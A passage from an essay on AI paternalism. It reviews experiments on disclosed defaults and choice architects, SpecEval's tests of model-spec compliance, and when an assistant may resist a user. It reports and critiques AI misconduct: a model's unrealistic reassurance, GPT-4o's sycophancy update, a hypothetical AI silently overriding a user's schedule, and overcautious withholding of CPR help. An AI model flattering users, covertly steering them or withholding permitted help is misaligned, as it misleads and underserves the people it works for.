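In 2015, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* with at least 758 Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers. They asked people to complete an imaginary advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments you would want if you were near death and too ill to say. The form already had an answer ticked for five treatments, such as dialysis. The ticked answers favoured comfort for half the participants and prolonging life for the other half. Some people learned about this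 difference before they filled in the form. The rest learned about it afterwards, then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort when comfort was ticked | Chose comfort when prolonging life was ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before filling in the form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Afterwards, answering again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

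The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without eliminating it. This suggests that people can be influenced openly, but that telling them about the influence may not free them from it. The people in the last row knew that researchers had picked their first answers at random, and they had a blank form to fill in, yet about two-thirds of the effect remained. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have led people to think about the choice differently. So if an AI acts first and explains afterwards, the person may not go back to what they would have chosen on their own, even if undoing the change is easy.

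The form also asked about people's overall goal for their care. More than 75% of every group chose comfort over a longer life. The default changed people's answers about particular treatments but not about this goal. They were highly educated, so their goals may have been unusually settled. In an earlier study of seriously ill patients completing real directives, defaults had a large effect on general goals too.

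A nudge changes how a choice is presented to make one option more likely without forbidding the others. In most later experiments, nudges still worked when they were disclosed. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that, on average, nudges affected choices more when the researchers disclosed them. Disclosure had no clear effect on how people felt about the nudge or whoever was behind it. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, names a single study in which disclosure weakened a nudge, reducing the share of participants who chose the favored option from 62% to 50%.

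This evidence is narrow. Defaults account for 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The benefit of disclosure also disappeared when they looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge, though few studies did. There is no good evidence that disclosure makes nudges stronger, and little for Bovens's view that it makes them weaker.

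Much of what a scheduling assistant does is set defaults. It could tell Maria, "I've left Saturday free because I think you're overworking, and you can put the shop back with one tap." The experiments suggest that the default would still have much of its effect even though she knew that it existed, what it was for and who set it. They don't show what would happen if the AI told her about subtler influence, such as months of carefully chosen reminders of her friends.

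### How people use the power to correct others

People who can restrict someone else's choices face much the same decision as an AI that suspects an error. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), for example, participants could remove impatient options from another person's menu. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, reports that people in such experiments tend to push others towards what they would choose themselves, but leave those others some room to decide. Ambuehl and colleagues called this *projective paternalism*.

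Grossmann tested whether people intervene less when the other person knows more. In his experiments, a "chooser" picks between a sure sum of money and a lottery. A second person, the "choice architect", knows the odds and can either let him choose or impose an option. Her own pay doesn't depend on what he gets. In the larger experiment, with 600 students, 22% of architects imposed an option when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, but only 8% did when he knew them exactly. In an earlier experiment with 300 students, interventions became steadily rarer the more the chooser knew.

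So most architects didn't interfere even when the chooser didn't know the odds, and informing the chooser prevented most of the remaining interference. But when the chooser had an even chance of knowing the odds, 31% of architects intervened, more than when he certainly didn't know them. Grossmann can only speculate about why. An AI will often be unsure what someone knows, but unlike these architects, it can ask.

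Architects could also tell a chooser the odds, and about 80% did. Among architects who could both inform and intervene, those who imposed an option were about 30 percentage points less likely to have told the chooser the odds. Architects were also about 13 points less likely to inform the chooser if they expected his ignorance to lead him to the option they themselves preferred. Grossmann calls this "paternalism by omission". It was rare, and he found it in an exploratory analysis, but it is a reason to be suspicious of anyone, including an AI's designers, who says people are better off not knowing.

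One part of the experiment comes remarkably close to extrapolated volition. Grossmann told each architect which option an uninformed chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. An AI that extrapolates someone's wishes has to estimate this, but the architects simply received the answer. To measure what they did with it, he used the formula

*W*(*z*) = *φU*(*z*) + (1 − *φ*)*V*(*z*)

*W*(*z*) is how good the architect thinks it is to impose option *z*. *U*(*z*) is 1 if she prefers *z* herself and 0 otherwise, and *V*(*z*) is the same for the chooser. The weight *φ* measures how much her own taste counts, so it would be 0 if she only wanted to give him what he would want. Grossmann estimated *φ* at 0.43, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64.

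If the chooser would want the lottery and the architect prefers the sure sum, imposing the lottery scores 0.57 and imposing the sure sum scores 0.43. The model also includes a lot of random variation in architects' choices, so by these estimates an architect who intervenes gives the chooser the option he would want only about 53% of the time.

Some architects imposed an option that neither they nor the chooser preferred. When both preferred the sure sum, 43 of 54 intervening architects imposed it. But when both preferred the lottery, only 12 of 23 imposed it, and the other 11 imposed the sure sum. The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant. One explanation Grossmann considers is that the architects didn't want to feel responsible if the lottery paid nothing. AI developers may have a similar bias, since people are more likely to blame them for a risk an assistant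 encouraged than for one it talked someone out of. An assistant built by cautious developers could come to treat people's willingness to take risks as an error.

### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their assistants should behave, which OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such rules. One model wrote 20 test prompts for each rule, the models under test answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. For the main results, each model judged its own answers. A company's model should at least follow the company's rules according to its own judgment.

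On average, Anthropic's models complied with their company's rules in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The researchers deliberately mixed weak tests with difficult ones, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary conversations. They are also out of date, because the models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer ones have replaced, and the Anthropic rules dated from 2023. The study is now more useful for what it shows about the rules.

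One OpenAI rule is that the assistant should be "rationally optimistic". In a test of this rule, a student who had failed an exam asked for encouragement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement, while GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees about the future. GPT-4.1's response is very close to what Joe does when he tells Bob that the presentation went well. It assumes that the student needs comfort more than an accurate picture, and it doesn't tell the student about this assumption.

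Under another OpenAI rule, the assistant should "proactively try to prevent" imminent harm without overstepping, judging the person, or prescribing a solution. It should suggest safety precautions, admit its lack of expertise and keep its advice generic. This resembles Mill's advice about the unsafe bridge, but Mill made an exception for emergencies, and OpenAI's rule worked poorly in one. Several models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific, and most models got a low score for preventing harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it.

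The mistake would matter much more if a company trained its models on the judges' scores, because the training would teach them to withhold help that could save a life. It could also make an assistant too vague with someone at risk of suicide, when it should ask directly whether they are safe.

Under OpenAI's rule on refusals, a refusal should usually be one sentence long and never preachy, with exceptions for risky situations. Claude models did badly on this rule because their refusals were long and sometimes sounded judgmental. Yudkowsky's plea that an AI should "shut up and help" is somewhat persuasive here, because someone who asks for a recipe hasn't asked for an assessment of their character, and an assistant can decline a request without giving one.

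### What today's assistants do

Today's assistants respond to conversations without extrapolating anyone's volition. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main methods developers use to shape them. Developers train models to produce the kinds of replies that people rank highest, have them criticise their own drafts against written principles, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and use separate filters to look for harmful content. None of these methods works out what you in particular would want if you knew more or thought for longer. Zhao and colleagues' research prototype comes closer, but it only guessed at people's current motives from their screens.

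When an assistant contradicts a mistaken user, then, it is producing a reply that fits its training. It hasn't found an error in their values the way Maria's imaginary AI has. Training can also make an assistant agree with mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues recount that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI attributed this to weighting different kinds of feedback wrongly. A sycophantic assistant might tell Maria on Monday that her devotion to the shop is admirable, and on Tuesday that selling it would be brave. It deprives her of disagreement that might help her notice a mistake, though it doesn't silently correct her.

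Assistants can still steer people quietly in less ambitious ways. A reply can leave out an awkward fact, as Grossmann's less forthcoming architects did, or offer false comfort. The company can also change which model answers or the hidden instructions it follows. Suppose someone writes that they feel hopeless, and the company passes the conversation to a more cautious model without telling them. This doesn't change the person's values, and the new model may well give better help. But if the replies sound different, the person may think they said something wrong and stop talking.

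The experiments suggest that the company should tell people when it switches models. People resented well-meant deception even when they liked the outcome, and disclosing defaults did little to weaken their effect. The company could switch models immediately and have the new one explain in a sentence that it is there because the person seems to be having a hard time. The company shouldn't delay the help to give this explanation or to get the person's approval.

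Laukkonen and colleagues list the typical safeguards for self-harm content as training models to refuse and using software to detect it. An assistant should refuse to help someone harm themselves, but refusing doesn't by itself put that person in touch with anyone who can support them.

### When an assistant may resist a stated preference

Laukkonen and colleagues, from universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, and that an assistant can avoid every forbidden behaviour without doing its users much good. They want AI to also support people's *flourishing*, which includes health, relationships, purpose and character. An assistant with that aim will sometimes have a reason not to give people what they ask for, so its designers have to decide when it may resist.

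For Laukkonen and colleagues, the answer depends on who sets the goal. In *consented guidance*, a person authorises the assistant to help align their immediate actions with their deeper goals. In *technocratic imposition*, somebody else defines or enforces those goals. People should be able to choose either an assistant that simply follows instructions or one that helps them develop over the long term. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that an assistant becomes paternalistic if it has hidden values, pushes people towards a narrow set of goals, and justifies this as being for their own good.

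This rules out silent correction that nobody has authorised, but it leaves some difficult cases. Suppose Maria chooses the more demanding assistant and asks it on Monday to stop her working on Saturdays. On Friday she tells it to book her a Saturday shift. Both instructions are hers, and she agreed to be guided without saying how firmly. The assistant could remind her of what she said on Monday and then book the shift, wait an hour before booking it, or refuse. Unlike Jessica, Maria hasn't said when others should override her, and she isn't ill, so the assistant should probably just remind her and book the shift.

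A company can influence which kind of assistant people choose. If its sign-up page selects long-term guidance by default, some people will accept guidance they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, and telling them about the default won't completely fix that. Selecting simple obedience by default has the same problem. The company could make people choose without a default, but its descriptions of the options could still sway them, for example by promising that guidance will help them with "reaching your full potential".

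Someone who chose the obedient assistant may later be in danger and tell it to stop suggesting that they get help. Their earlier choice was about ordinary requests, so the assistant can't reasonably treat it as a decision about a crisis. Obeying completely could leave them alone with the danger, but repeating a stock message may drive them away. The assistant can drop the stock message, say openly that it is still worried, and keep encouraging them to contact someone.
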